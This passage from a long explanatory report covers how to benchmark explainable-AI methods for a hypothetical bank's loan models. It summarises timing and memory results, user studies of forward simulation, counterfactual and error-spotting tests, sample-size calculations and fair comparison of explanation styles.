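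Memory can limit a method more than processing time does. *Verified SHAP* (2026) increased the sample size of several SHAP estimators until each ran out of GPU memory. Some methods use more memory to save time. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) describes an algorithm that calculates a table for each tree in advance, so that each explanation takes fewer steps. The table's size grows with L × 2ᴰ, where L is the number of leaves and D is the tree's depth. A tree of depth 5 with 32 leaves needs about 1,000 entries, but a full tree of depth 15 needs about a billion, or 8.6 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. The benchmark should therefore record each pipeline's peak memory use.

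Energy is power multiplied by time. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) adds up the power drawn by the processor, the GPU and the memory. At a constant 50 watts, C would use about 0.01 kilowatt-hours for the 10,000 explanations and D about 0.28. On one machine with constant power, energy is proportional to time and adds nothing to the comparison, but it matters when one pipeline uses a GPU and another doesn't. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) distinguishes tools that measure the whole machine's energy use from tools that estimate one program's share, so the bank should use the same kind for every pipeline.

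### The Rule of Thumb timings

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) compares a new explainer of the same name with SHAP and LIME on a laptop. The explainer fits one additive model to the original model's outputs, hiding random features during training. It then takes each feature's score directly from the additive model, without calling the original again. One test covered 7,896 predictions by a logistic regression on home-loan data. The per-explanation times below are the total times minus set-up time, divided by 7,896.

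| Explainer | Set-up time | Total time | Per-explanation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.002 s | 522 s | 0.066 s |
| LIME (extrapolated) | 0.001 s | 2,310 s | 0.29 s |
| Rule of Thumb | 0.66 s | 0.78 s | 0.000016 s |

Rule of Thumb was 666 times as fast as SHAP overall and made up for its longer set-up time after about ten explanations. The speed-up depends on the number of explanations. In another test with only 154 explanations, Rule of Thumb was about nine times as fast.

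Rawal and colleagues estimated the LIME figure by multiplying the measured time by five, because the software used 1,000 altered copies per explanation instead of the usual 5,000. The measured run took about 462 seconds, or 0.059 seconds per explanation, which is slightly faster than SHAP. The ranking of SHAP and LIME in this table therefore depends on the number of copies.

SHAP's time is also a poor guide to how quickly this particular model can be explained. A logistic regression is linear before its final conversion to a probability, and the exact SHAP values of a linear model follow from a simple formula. The freight study used that formula to check its KernelSHAP code. Using the formula here would require no sampling and would probably take far less than 522 seconds.

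Rule of Thumb's advantage is more convincing for a language model that predicts the outcome of court appeals. Without a GPU, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation and less than 0.0001 seconds for each one after that, so it was faster from the first case.

Rawal and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, so an independent repeat would be useful. The explainers also measure different things. SHAP estimates how a feature's value moves the prediction away from the average, while Rule of Thumb estimates how much knowing that value helps someone guess the prediction. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowered it according to Rule of Thumb. A bank that switched to the faster explainer would therefore give its loan officers a different explanation.

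## Testing what people understand

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they test what people can do after seeing an explanation. Baer and colleagues treat each ability as evidence of understanding, but don't assume that any single one captures all of it.

### Four abilities and their tests

| Ability | Test | Invented question for a loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Forward simulation | Will the model approve or refuse this applicant? |
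| Predict the effect of a change | Counterfactual question | The model refused this applicant, whose debts are 45% of income. Would it still refuse at 35%? |
| Describe how the model decides | Stating the rule | Which facts about an applicant matter most to the model, and in what way? |
| Check the model | Spotting errors | The model approved this applicant. Would you overrule it? |

Forward simulation and counterfactual questions are easy to score because the model's output is the correct answer. If the boosted trees approve an applicant who later defaults, an officer who predicted "approve" is still right, because the task is to predict the model's decision rather than whether the applicant will repay.

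Answers that state the rule take more work to score because somebody has to judge them. In the study by Baer and colleagues, two researchers separately sorted 200 written answers into correct, incorrect and no pattern. They agreed on 173 and settled the rest by discussion. True-or-false statements avoid this work. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, designed a survey in which people check a statement against a decision tree, for example that people who smoke more than 15 cigarettes a day are likely to get cancer. Checking a statement is easier than answering an open question because the participant doesn't have to find the pattern unaided and can guess.

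Spotting errors is the only one of the four tests that depends on the true outcomes. The test has to include correct decisions as well as wrong ones. In the invented test data, the boosted trees approve 810 applicants, of whom 70 default and 740 repay. An officer who overruled every approval would catch all 70 defaulters but turn away 740 good customers, so the bank should count both.

An explanation can score well on one of these tests and badly on another, and the choice of questions can favour one explanation style. The bank should therefore use all four tests and report each result separately.

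### Simulation gain

The raw score on a forward simulation test is hard to interpret. An officer who always answered "approve" would match the boosted trees 81% of the time, just like the surrogate that approved everybody. Simulation gain removes what people can do without help:

Simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose that in a pilot test, officers who see the SHAP chart correctly predict 74% of the decisions, while officers who see only the applicant's details predict 62%. The simulation gain is 12 percentage points. Without the second group, the bank might credit the explanation with all 24 points above 50%, twice the simulation gain.

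Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose the same measure, which they call "explanation utility", in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of neural networks' internal workings). They also define "debugging utility" as the share of model errors that people fix with an explanation, minus the share they fix without one. The bank could subtract a baseline in this way for each of its four tests.

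Balancing the model's right and wrong decisions, as suggested earlier, makes guessing less useful. If half of the right decisions and half of the wrong ones are approvals, an officer who always answers "approve" also scores only 50%. The no-explanation group is still necessary because people learn something about a model just from watching its decisions.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that this learning can be considerable. They tested six explainers that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network. Of the 1,150 people they recruited online, 723 passed the screening, which left about 30 per group for each of three tasks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Most groups saw highlighting on the images they studied.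 One group saw none, and another saw highlighting unrelated to the network.

In one task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, rather than the animal. Another task used leaves from two plant families that lay people can't tell apart by shape. The last used two species of fox that the network often confused. The table gives the accuracy without an explanation and the gains from three of the explainers, averaged over the three rounds.

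| Highlighting | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Saliency | +4.0 points | +9.6 | +0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Unrelated to the network | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |

People who saw no explanation correctly predicted three out of four answers about the leaves. Grad-CAM was by far the best explainer for huskies and wolves, but its gain on the leaves was not statistically significant, and it had the lowest score of all on the foxes. None of the six explainers helped significantly with the foxes. The unrelated highlighting gave little or no benefit on any task, so the explainers' large gains did not come merely from giving people something extra to look at.

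Colin and colleagues suggest that highlighting fails when the classes look alike because it shows which parts of an image influenced the network, but not which features of those parts mattered. For example, highlighting a fox's ears does not show whether their shape or their colour was important. The explainers' gains were indeed smaller where the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more similar, but with only three tasks, this explanation is plausible rather than established.

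They reported each result as a ratio of the two accuracies, which for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. A ratio makes the same improvement look larger when the baseline is low. Going from 50% to 60% gives 1.20, while going from 80% to 90% gives 1.13. A difference in points avoids this, but a baseline of 90% leaves room for a gain of at most 10 points. If officers can already guess most of what the shallow tree will do, its display will have a small simulation gain even though they understand the model well. The bank should report both accuracies along with the gain.

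An explanation can also give away the answer. The invented SHAP chart ends with a risk of 62%, so an officer who knows the limit is 50% can work out the refusal without looking at the bars. Colin and colleagues prevented this by hiding the highlighting during the test. They let people look back at the images they had studied, so that the test would depend less on memory. The bank could do the same, or leave the chart visible and remove the total and anything else that reveals it.

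If the bank tests the same people before and after showing them explanations, as Hase and Bansal did, participants may improve just from practice. A group that takes both tests without seeing an explanation would show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

### Faithfulness and understanding

Colin and colleagues also found that the explainers with the best deletion scores didn't give the largest gains. If anything, the relationship was slightly negative. This comparison can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the explainers' pictures also differed in complexity and appearance.

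Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlighting on their artificial curves. Each curve had 200 points and moved up and down at random. Somewhere along it, they added a 30-point peak for class A or a 30-point valley for class B. The random movements produced similar peaks and valleys, so people needed the highlighting to know which one determined the class. The highlighting marked a place without revealing the class, so it could stay on the screen during the test.

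Because the AI was simulated, the researchers knew the correct explanation exactly. To make the highlighting 85% correct, they shifted it so that 15% of it covered a neighbouring stretch of the curve. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness and made 20 predictions with feedback, then 20 without. Only the last 20 counted, and guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Correctness of the highlighting | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
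|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean.

Less faithful highlighting lowered accuracy. Compared with fully correct highlighting, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The drop from 70% to 55% was only 1.9 points, and the team could rule out a loss of 10 points or more.

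Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold between 70% and 100%, below which further errors in an explanation make little difference. But the scores at 70% were also close to chance, which left them little room to fall. Guessing on 20 questions would produce scores with a standard deviation of about .112, not much less than the .125 in the lowest group. An easier task might have shown a further decline.

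Even with fully correct highlighting, only 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 answers right. When asked what the AI relied on, 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured areas and did not mention the curve. They may not have understood the display, which more faithful highlighting would not fix.

A low faithfulness score is therefore a good reason to reject an explainer in a benchmark, but a high score doesn't show that people will understand its explanations. The percentages don't transfer to other measures, because 85% here means that 85% of the highlighting was in the right place, which isn't comparable to a score of 0.85 on a deletion test.

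The study also reveals a weakness of forward simulation, as people's scores didn't always match whether they could name the pattern. Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct highlighting, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Luck can't explain their scores, since someone guessing has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more of the 20 answers right. Some may have learned how to use the highlighting without working out the rule, and others may have known the rule but not been able to describe it. The reverse also happened when the highlighting was 85% correct, with nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern scoring below 80%.

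An officer who can predict the boosted trees' decisions may still give a customer the wrong reason for a refusal. If officers have to explain decisions, the bank needs to test whether they can state the rule.

The main gap in this otherwise careful design is the lack of a group that saw no explanation. Fully correct highlighting would raise simulation scores by 19 points if people without highlighting scored 50%, but the team didn't measure that baseline. The results also can't show whether highlighting that is 55% correct is useless or worse than none.

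### Format, size and arithmetic

An explanation that is part of the model is perfectly faithful, but people may still have trouble using it. In the decision-table experiment mentioned earlier, *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues had participants solve problems using models in four formats:

- decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and their outcomes
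- decision trees with two branches at each question
- ordinary rules, in which each condition concerns one feature, such as "debts above 40%"
- oblique rules, in which a condition combines several features, such as "debts plus ten times the number of missed payments above 55"

Participants did significantly better with decision tables in accuracy, response time and confidence, and voted them the easiest to use.

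Piltaver and colleagues note that larger models in the experiment also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, and that questions about the model's logic, such as whether a statement about it is true, were considerably harder than classifying a new case. The participants were inexperienced students with similar backgrounds, so the advantage of tables may not hold for people who use trees every day.

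"Larger" can mean several things, and *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested which of them slow people down. The study used decision sets, which are unordered groups of if-then rules. The rules described the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted the model's recommendation, checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one fact would alter the answer.

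The researchers varied one kind of complexity in each experiment:

- Length: the set had 2, 5 or 10 rules, and the outcome of each rule had two or five parts.
- New concepts: the rules used one, three or five combinations of conditions, sometimes with a name of their own. In a loan model, "strained" might mean debts above 40% of income or a missed payment, and other rules would then refer to "strained" applicants.
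- Repetition: the facts of the case appeared two to five times in the rules.

New concepts increased response time the most, by up to about 20 seconds. Greater length added about 10 seconds, and repetition added a few seconds at most. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds and each additional rule about 1 second. The effects ranked in the same order in both settings, food and medicine, and in all three tasks, although the effect of length was statistically significant in only one setting.

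People took 13 seconds longer for medicine and 8 seconds longer for food when a concept had its own name than when its conditions were written out inside the rule. The researchers had expected the opposite. A benchmark that only counts rules or nodes would not measure either effect, and might give a better score to a model that replaces long conditions with new terms.

These results come from people who are already comfortable with logic. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because the others made mistakes on the practice questions. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation questions, and people answered them less accurately.

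Even a very small model can be hard to use if the arithmetic is unfamiliar. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The weights act on the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature with a weight of 1.61, where raising the feature by one unit multiplies the odds by 5.

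Alice has a risk of 10%, so her odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111. Multiplying her odds by 5 gives 0.556, which converts back to a risk of 0.556 / 1.556 = 36%. Bob starts at 25%, so his odds go from 0.333 to 1.667 and his risk rises to 62.5%. The same weight and the same change add 26 points to Alice's risk and 37.5 to Bob's. If the limit is 50%, only Bob crosses it, and neither of them could tell this from the weight.

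Dervovic and colleagues tested 36 AI researchers and practitioners at a large bank. Each participant saw the weights of small models with two features, along with a case and the model's output for it. They then saw a new value for one feature and had to say whether the output would rise or fall, and whether it would change by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. For each logistic model, they answered the same questions about a simplified version that adds a fixed number of percentage points per unit of a feature. In the example, this version would add 31 points for both Alice and Bob.

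When the question was about the size of the change, "don't know" was the most common answer for the logistic models, and correct answers were the least common. For the simplified versions, most answers were correct. The share of correct answers was 23 to 50 percentage points higher for the simplified versions (95% confidence interval). For questions about the direction of the change, the difference was only 3 to 16 points, since the sign of the weight shows the direction.

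The participants were specialists, so lack of training can't explain the result. But the researchers deliberately didn't tell them what kind of model they were looking at. Specialists who knew it was a logistic regression could have used the odds calculation, so the study shows only that the weights alone are not enough.

The finding matters for pipeline B because an EBM classifier also adds up its curves before converting the sum into a probability, so the same step on a curve can change the risk by different amounts for different applicants. The bank should include counterfactual questions about the size of a change, because questions about its direction would hardly reveal the problem.

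### Noticing the model's errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could predict a model well did not notice more of its mistakes than other people did. Their experiments on flat prices involved 3,800 people in total.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each flat, they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The gap between their guess and the prediction measures forward simulation for a model that outputs numbers, and the gap between the prediction and their own estimate measures how closely they followed the model.

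The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this prediction less than people who saw only the output. A repeat with 750 new participants and lower prices gave the same result.

People could have used the weights to find the fault, so the weights most likely distracted them from the flat itself. Two further experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out that a flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

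For ordinary flats, people with the model estimated prices better than the group without it. For a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with the model did worse, because its prediction raised their estimates. A benchmark that used only typical cases would have missed this harm.

The experiments show that forward simulation can't replace a test of error spotting. The two-feature model with visible weights was the easiest to predict, but gave people no advantage in correcting its mistakes. The experiments tested only one kind of error, on two flats, so they don't prove that showing a model's workings always makes errors harder to notice.

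The bank should use several kinds of error, such as a wrongly recorded income or an applicant unlike any in the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always put the unusual flats last, because people trust a model less once they have seen it fail. The bank could likewise test forward simulation before error spotting.

### Response time and confidence

Response time can reveal differences between explanations that lead to equally accurate answers. Lage and colleagues told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so more complex explanations slowed them down but had no clear effect on their accuracy.

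Suppose that in the invented pilot, officers using the tree and officers using the SHAP chart both predict 74% of decisions correctly, but those using the tree take 20 seconds per case and those using the chart take 45. Over the bank's 10,000 cases, the tree would save 69 hours of work.

Response times mean little without accuracy, because guessing is the fastest way to answer. If an explanation makes people faster but less accurate, it may have made them careless. All groups should therefore get the same instructions about speed, and the bank should report time and accuracy side by side.

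How researchers process the times can also affect the comparison. Lage and colleagues subtracted each person's average response time from each of that person's response times, which removes differences between fast and slow readers. This worked because every participant saw several levels of complexity. If each officer used only one pipeline, subtracting the averages would also remove the difference between the pipelines. The bank could instead adjust for how long each officer took on the same practice questions.

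Lage and colleagues averaged response times over correct answers only. This keeps quick wrong guesses out of the average, but it can make a confusing explanation seem quick to understand if only the fastest readers answer correctly. Reporting the times for all answers as well would reveal this.

In the timing procedure that Piltaver and colleagues describe, each question stays hidden until the participant presses a start button, and the clock stops when they press another button to finish. Each task starts with a practice question on a different subject. People speed up as they learn and slow down as they tire, so the order of the questions varies to make each one appear equally often in every position.

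Confidence ratings are most useful when the researcher asks for one after every answer, before revealing whether the answer was right. The researcher can then compare each rating with the result, which a general rating of satisfaction with the explanation doesn't allow. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.3 for correct answers and 2.5 for wrong ones would mean that officers know when they have not understood. An average of 4.3 for both would be a warning that officers would act on their mistakes without asking for help.

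Confidence ratings shouldn't replace a measure of what people do. In the first flat-price experiment, people were slightly more confident (by 0.25 on a five-point scale) in the two-feature model with visible weights than in the eight-feature model without them, but their own estimates followed the two models equally closely. The second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

### How many people to test

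The number of participants depends on the smallest difference that would matter and on how much individual scores vary. To compare the average accuracy of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × s² / d²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *d* is the difference to detect. The value 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when the researcher has predicted which group will do better. The value 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

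Baer and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of .173, which gives the 8.6 points mentioned earlier for 50 people per group. Detecting 5 points takes:

n = 2 × 6.18 × 0.0299 / 0.0025 ≈ 148

The number of people needed grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a difference a little over half as large takes almost three times as many.

Both figures are optimistic for the bank. The standard deviations in the two groups with the most correct highlighting were .237 and .179. With that much variation, 50 people per group would be enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points, and detecting 5 points would take about 218 per group. The bank also may not know in advance which pipeline will do better, and allowing for a difference in either direction replaces 1.645 with 1.960 and raises the 148 to 188.

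Comparing simulation gains takes even more people. To test whether the tree's display produces a larger gain than the SHAP chart, the bank needs two groups for each model, one that sees the explanation and one that doesn't. The accuracy of each of the four groups adds random error, so detecting a 5-point difference between the gains takes about 296 people per group, or nearly 1,200 in all, even with the smaller spread.

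Asking each person more questions can't make up for testing too few people. If 50 officers answer 20 questions each, the 1,000 answers aren't independent, because an officer who has misunderstood the chart will get many of them wrong. In the group with fully correct highlighting, most of the spread in scores came from real differences between people, so asking 40 questions instead of 20 would have reduced the standard deviation only from .237 to about .228.

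Testing five pipelines with 148 people per group would require 740 loan officers, more than most banks could spare. If the bank would change its choice only for a difference of at least 10 points, 37 people per group would be enough with the assumed spread, and 55 with the spread that Baer and colleagues observed. To decide how many officers to recruit, the bank could measure the spread of scores in a small pilot and use it in the formula.

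## Comparing different explanation styles fairly

A test with enough participants can still be biased, because each type of question favors the explanation style that nearly shows the answer. Forward simulation, which asks participants to predict the model's output, favors decision trees because participants can follow the branches to the output. Questions about which changes to the input would alter the output favor counterfactuals, and questions about which feature matters most favor SHAP charts.

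### How the questions can decide the winner

Suppose the bank now runs its full test, with three types of question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. These invented scores replace the pilot's.

| Pipeline (invented) | Forward simulation | Counterfactual questions | Which feature matters most | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tree | 85 | 70 | 65 | 73.3 |
| B: EBM curves | 76 | 65 | 82 | 74.3 |
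| C: SHAP chart | 68 | 55 | 88 | 70.3 |
| D: counterfactuals | 66 | 85 | 55 | 68.7 |

A different explanation style scores highest on each question type. The tree would rank first in a test that used only forward simulation, and the counterfactuals would rank first in one that used only questions about changes. B has the highest average even though it doesn't rank first on any question type, but it leads A by only one percentage point.

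Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the bias. Assume for simplicity that people without an explanation score 62%, 50% and 40% on the three question types, whichever model they are tested on. C then gains 48 points on the feature questions but only 5 on the counterfactual questions, while D gains 15 and 35.

Questions of the same type can also favour different explanation styles. For the refused applicant in the earlier example, the counterfactual was that the loan would have been approved with debts at 33% of income. This almost answers whether the model would still refuse with debts at 35%, but it doesn't help with what would happen if the applicant had missed no payments. The SHAP chart is more useful for the second question, because the 15-point contribution from missed payments suggests that the risk would fall from 62% to about 47% without them, below the bank's limit.

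The mix of questions can therefore change the ranking. Suppose three-quarters of the questions that produced D's 85% score were about the feature in the displayed counterfactual, and officers got 95% of those right but only 55% of the others. If only a quarter of the questions had been about that feature, D would have scored 65%, below the tree's 70%.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) keeps a language model's explanations the same and compares sets of counterfactual questions to see which one produces the largest gain in accuracy. This can show what the explanations are useful for, but a benchmark that chose its questions this way for one explanation style would favor that style.

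### Experiments that compare styles

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods with forward simulation and counterfactual questions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and ten returned for a second test with different data and a different method. One dataset contained sentences from film reviews, which a neural network classified as positive or negative. The other contained records of people, and the network predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

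The methods covered several styles:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule under which the prediction would very probably stay the same.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of edits leading to a similar input with the opposite prediction.
- Prototype showed the most similar typical case and the features that made it similar.
- Composite combined the other four.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted the outputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a case, the model's prediction and an edited version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without an explanation and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the edits changed the model's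 prediction.

The table shows how accuracy changed after people saw the explanations, based on 2,166 answers.

| Method | Forward simulation (69.7% before) | Counterfactual questions (63.1% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 points | +5.3 points |
| Anchor | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Prototype ranked last on forward simulation but first on counterfactual questions, while LIME ranked first on forward simulation and fourth on counterfactual questions. Most of these differences could be due to chance, since the 95% margins of error were roughly 8 to 12 points. Of the ten results, only Prototype's counterfactual gain was statistically significant (p = 0.032), and one in ten is weak evidence. With both question types combined, LIME showed a significant gain of 11.3 points on the income data but a gain of only 1.0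 point on the film reviews.

Decision Boundary came last on counterfactual questions, even though it was the method that displayed a counterfactual. The edits in its explanations often differed from those in the questions. For one review, the explanation changed "bittersweet" to "sappy", while the question changed it to "teary" and altered two other words. A style has an advantage only if the questions are close to what it displays, so researchers can't assume that counterfactual explanations will do best on every counterfactual test.

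The two tests also differed in whether people could see the explanations, which were hidden during forward simulation but shown beside the case during the counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal suggest that Prototype's explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. If so, the change in ranking reflects the need to remember the explanations as well as the type of question.

More recent experiments also found that the best style depends on the task. In their comparison of trees and weights, Bin Rawshan and colleagues also asked participants to change one feature to flip the neural network's prediction. For wine, participants succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. For mushrooms, the two styles did not differ significantly, although the tree had been clearly better for forward simulation.

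The result for wine is surprising, because a tree shows exact thresholds and weights don't. Bin Rawshan and colleagues observed that people with trees made smaller changes, probably because they moved the value only just past a threshold they remembered. But the tree only approximated the network, so crossing the tree's threshold didn't always change the network's prediction. A tree's thresholds make it easy to answer counterfactual questions about the tree's own output, but they can mislead people about another model.

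Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, assigned 236 people to four groups. One group saw no explanations, and the other three saw feature scores, counterfactuals with single values or counterfactuals with ranges. Participants first estimated house prices with the AI's prediction and any explanation in view. Only the group that saw ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. Participants then predicted the AI's price for houses without seeing its prediction or an explanation, and no explanation style made a significant difference.

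Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges improve understanding of the model. The evidence is weak, because estimating the true price is a different task from predicting the AI's output. People made larger errors when they relied on their own judgment than when they followed the AI, so the group with ranges may have done better simply because it stayed closer to the AI's predictions. The differences among the three explanation styles were also not significant.

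### Displays that give away the answer

The SHAP chart and other displays can reveal the output people are supposed to predict, a problem known as label leakage. LIME's usual display includes the predicted probability. A counterfactual also leaks the output, since a change that would get the loan approved implies that the model rejected it. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same cases for the explanations and the predictions.

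The usual remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others. This prevents leakage but makes the test depend on memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported difficulty remembering what they had learned. Relying on memory hurts some styles more than others. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people who learned from the tree had a forward simulation accuracy of 78.7% for mushrooms when they could see it and 63.9% when they couldn't. For wine, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. People who learned from weights did about as well in both conditions. A benchmark that hides every explanation during the test would therefore put trees at a disadvantage.

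The bank's officers will have the display in front of them at work, so the test shouldn't depend on memory. During forward simulation, officers can keep the tree or the EBM curves in view, since these apply to all applicants. Officers using SHAP charts or counterfactuals can look back at explanations for other applicants, but can't see one for the applicant in the question. This gives the tree and the EBM curves an advantage because they describe the whole model, but that advantage should count only to the extent that officers need to predict decisions they haven't seen.

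Counterfactual questions cause less trouble because the participant already knows the original decision. The explanation of that decision can stay visible, as long as some questions ask about changes it doesn't mention.

Leakage can also come from the answer key. If the bank used SHAP to determine which feature matters most, the officers with SHAP charts could just copy the correct answer. The bank could instead replace each feature's value with values from other applicants and count how often the model's decision changes. This measure also involves a choice about what "matters" means, but it doesn't come from any of the displays being tested.

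### Baselines and prior knowledge

This comparison assumes that all the models have the same baseline, which is unlikely. Suppose officers without an explanation could predict 74% of the shallow tree's decisions instead of 62%. A's gain on forward simulation would fall from 23 points to 11. Its average gain over the three question types would fall from 22.7 to 18.7, and A would drop from second place to third, behind the SHAP chart.

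For each model, the group without explanations should see everything the other participants see except the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes such a procedure for counterfactual questions about a language model. The predictor first receives the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and later receives them again with an explanation. If the group without explanations didn't see the model's original answer, the gain attributed to the explanation would include the benefit of seeing that answer.

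Baselines also help control for prior knowledge, since a loan officer's experience raises scores both with and without an explanation. The control is incomplete because experience may help more with some explanation styles than with others. An experienced officer can probably tell which similarity between two applicants is relevant, while a novice given the same examples can't. A test on novices could therefore underrate example-based explanations.

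Researchers can remove most prior knowledge by inventing the subject matter, as Baer and colleagues did with their artificial curves. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, used features with names such as "x1" and "x2" and random relationships between them, because their participants were language models that had probably seen the original formula in training. Bin Rawshan and colleagues removed less prior knowledge, hiding only the meaning of the outcome and keeping feature names such as "Alcohol".

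Because the bank is testing on real loan cases, it should group officers by experience and then randomly assign the officers in each group to the pipelines. Otherwise, one pipeline might get most of the experienced officers.

### Feature names that people don't understand

A clear display helps little if readers don't know what the features mean. This can bias a comparison because the pipelines display different features. If "revolving utilisation" appears in the SHAP chart but not in the small tree, officers may do worse with the chart because they don't know the term.

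Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed a questionnaire to measure this problem before anyone builds an explanation. People rate statements about a feature from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There are eight statements for numerical features, such as income, and nine for features with categories, such as type of degree. They form two groups:

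- Understanding and measurement, with statements such as "I know what this feature measures."
- The feature's relation to the outcome, with statements such as "I think that the feature is important for the outcome."

The team started with the literature, interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups with lay people and ran a pilot with 89 participants. It then recruited 1,440 people in English-speaking countries, each of whom rated three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring. The team used the data from half of the participants to select the statements and find out which ones people answered in similar ways, then checked the result on the other half. Two groups of statements fitted the new answers much better than one group. On a measure of misfit where values up to 0.08 are acceptable, the numerical scale scored 0.034 with two groups and 0.185 with one.

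The scale measures what people think they understand, so somebody who is confidently wrong about a feature could give it a high score. The statements about the outcome also mix understanding with approval, since they include whether it is fair for the feature to influence the prediction. An officer may know what a postcode is and still object to its use in lending. For a benchmark, the bank should therefore look at the two groups of statements separately and use the scores for understanding and measurement to find unclear feature names.

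A follow-up by Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, tested whether choosing features with higher understandability scores improves explanations. It used one dataset on customers leaving a telephone company and another on recognising smokers from medical measurements. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five best-understood of the eight or nine most informative. In the medical data, the second model used age and weight in place of two features, including serum creatinine. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of each class that the model classifies correctly, changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

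The team then turned SHAP scores from both models into short texts. When 59 people rated the texts one at a time, the better-understood features made no significant difference to the ratings. When another 60 people compared two texts and chose the one they understood better, the estimated probability of choosing the text with the better-understood features was 64.5% for the telephone data and 71.6% for the medical data. Feature names therefore seem to affect which explanation people prefer. The study doesn't show that they affect what people can do with an explanation, because nobody had to predict the model's output.

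The bank could ask officers who won't take part in the main test to rate its 20 features for clarity, then rename or define the low-scoring ones in the same way for every pipeline. *OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) presents software for human tests of explainers that includes a guide to each dataset's features and shows participants a box of definitions next to the case. Removing unclear features from only one pipeline would create a new bias, because its model or explanation would be simpler as well as better worded.

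### Information, training, time and graphics

Some styles provide extra information. An explanation showing three past applicants and their outcomes gives the officer three more cases to learn from, and some of the gain may come from the cases themselves. To control for this, the other groups could see the same three applicants without being told that the model treats them as similar.

Equal study time is harder to define. Hase and Bansal gave everyone 16 explained cases to read at their own pace, but note that researchers could fix the time instead. The choice matters when some displays take longer to read. In the invented pilot, officers took 20 seconds per case with the tree and 45 with the SHAP chart. At those speeds, they could study 36 cases with the tree in 12 minutes but only 16 with the chart. If each group studied 16 cases, the chart group would have 12 minutes to learn about the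 model and the tree group just over five. The bank should fix the time if training hours are the limit in practice, and record how many cases each group studies.

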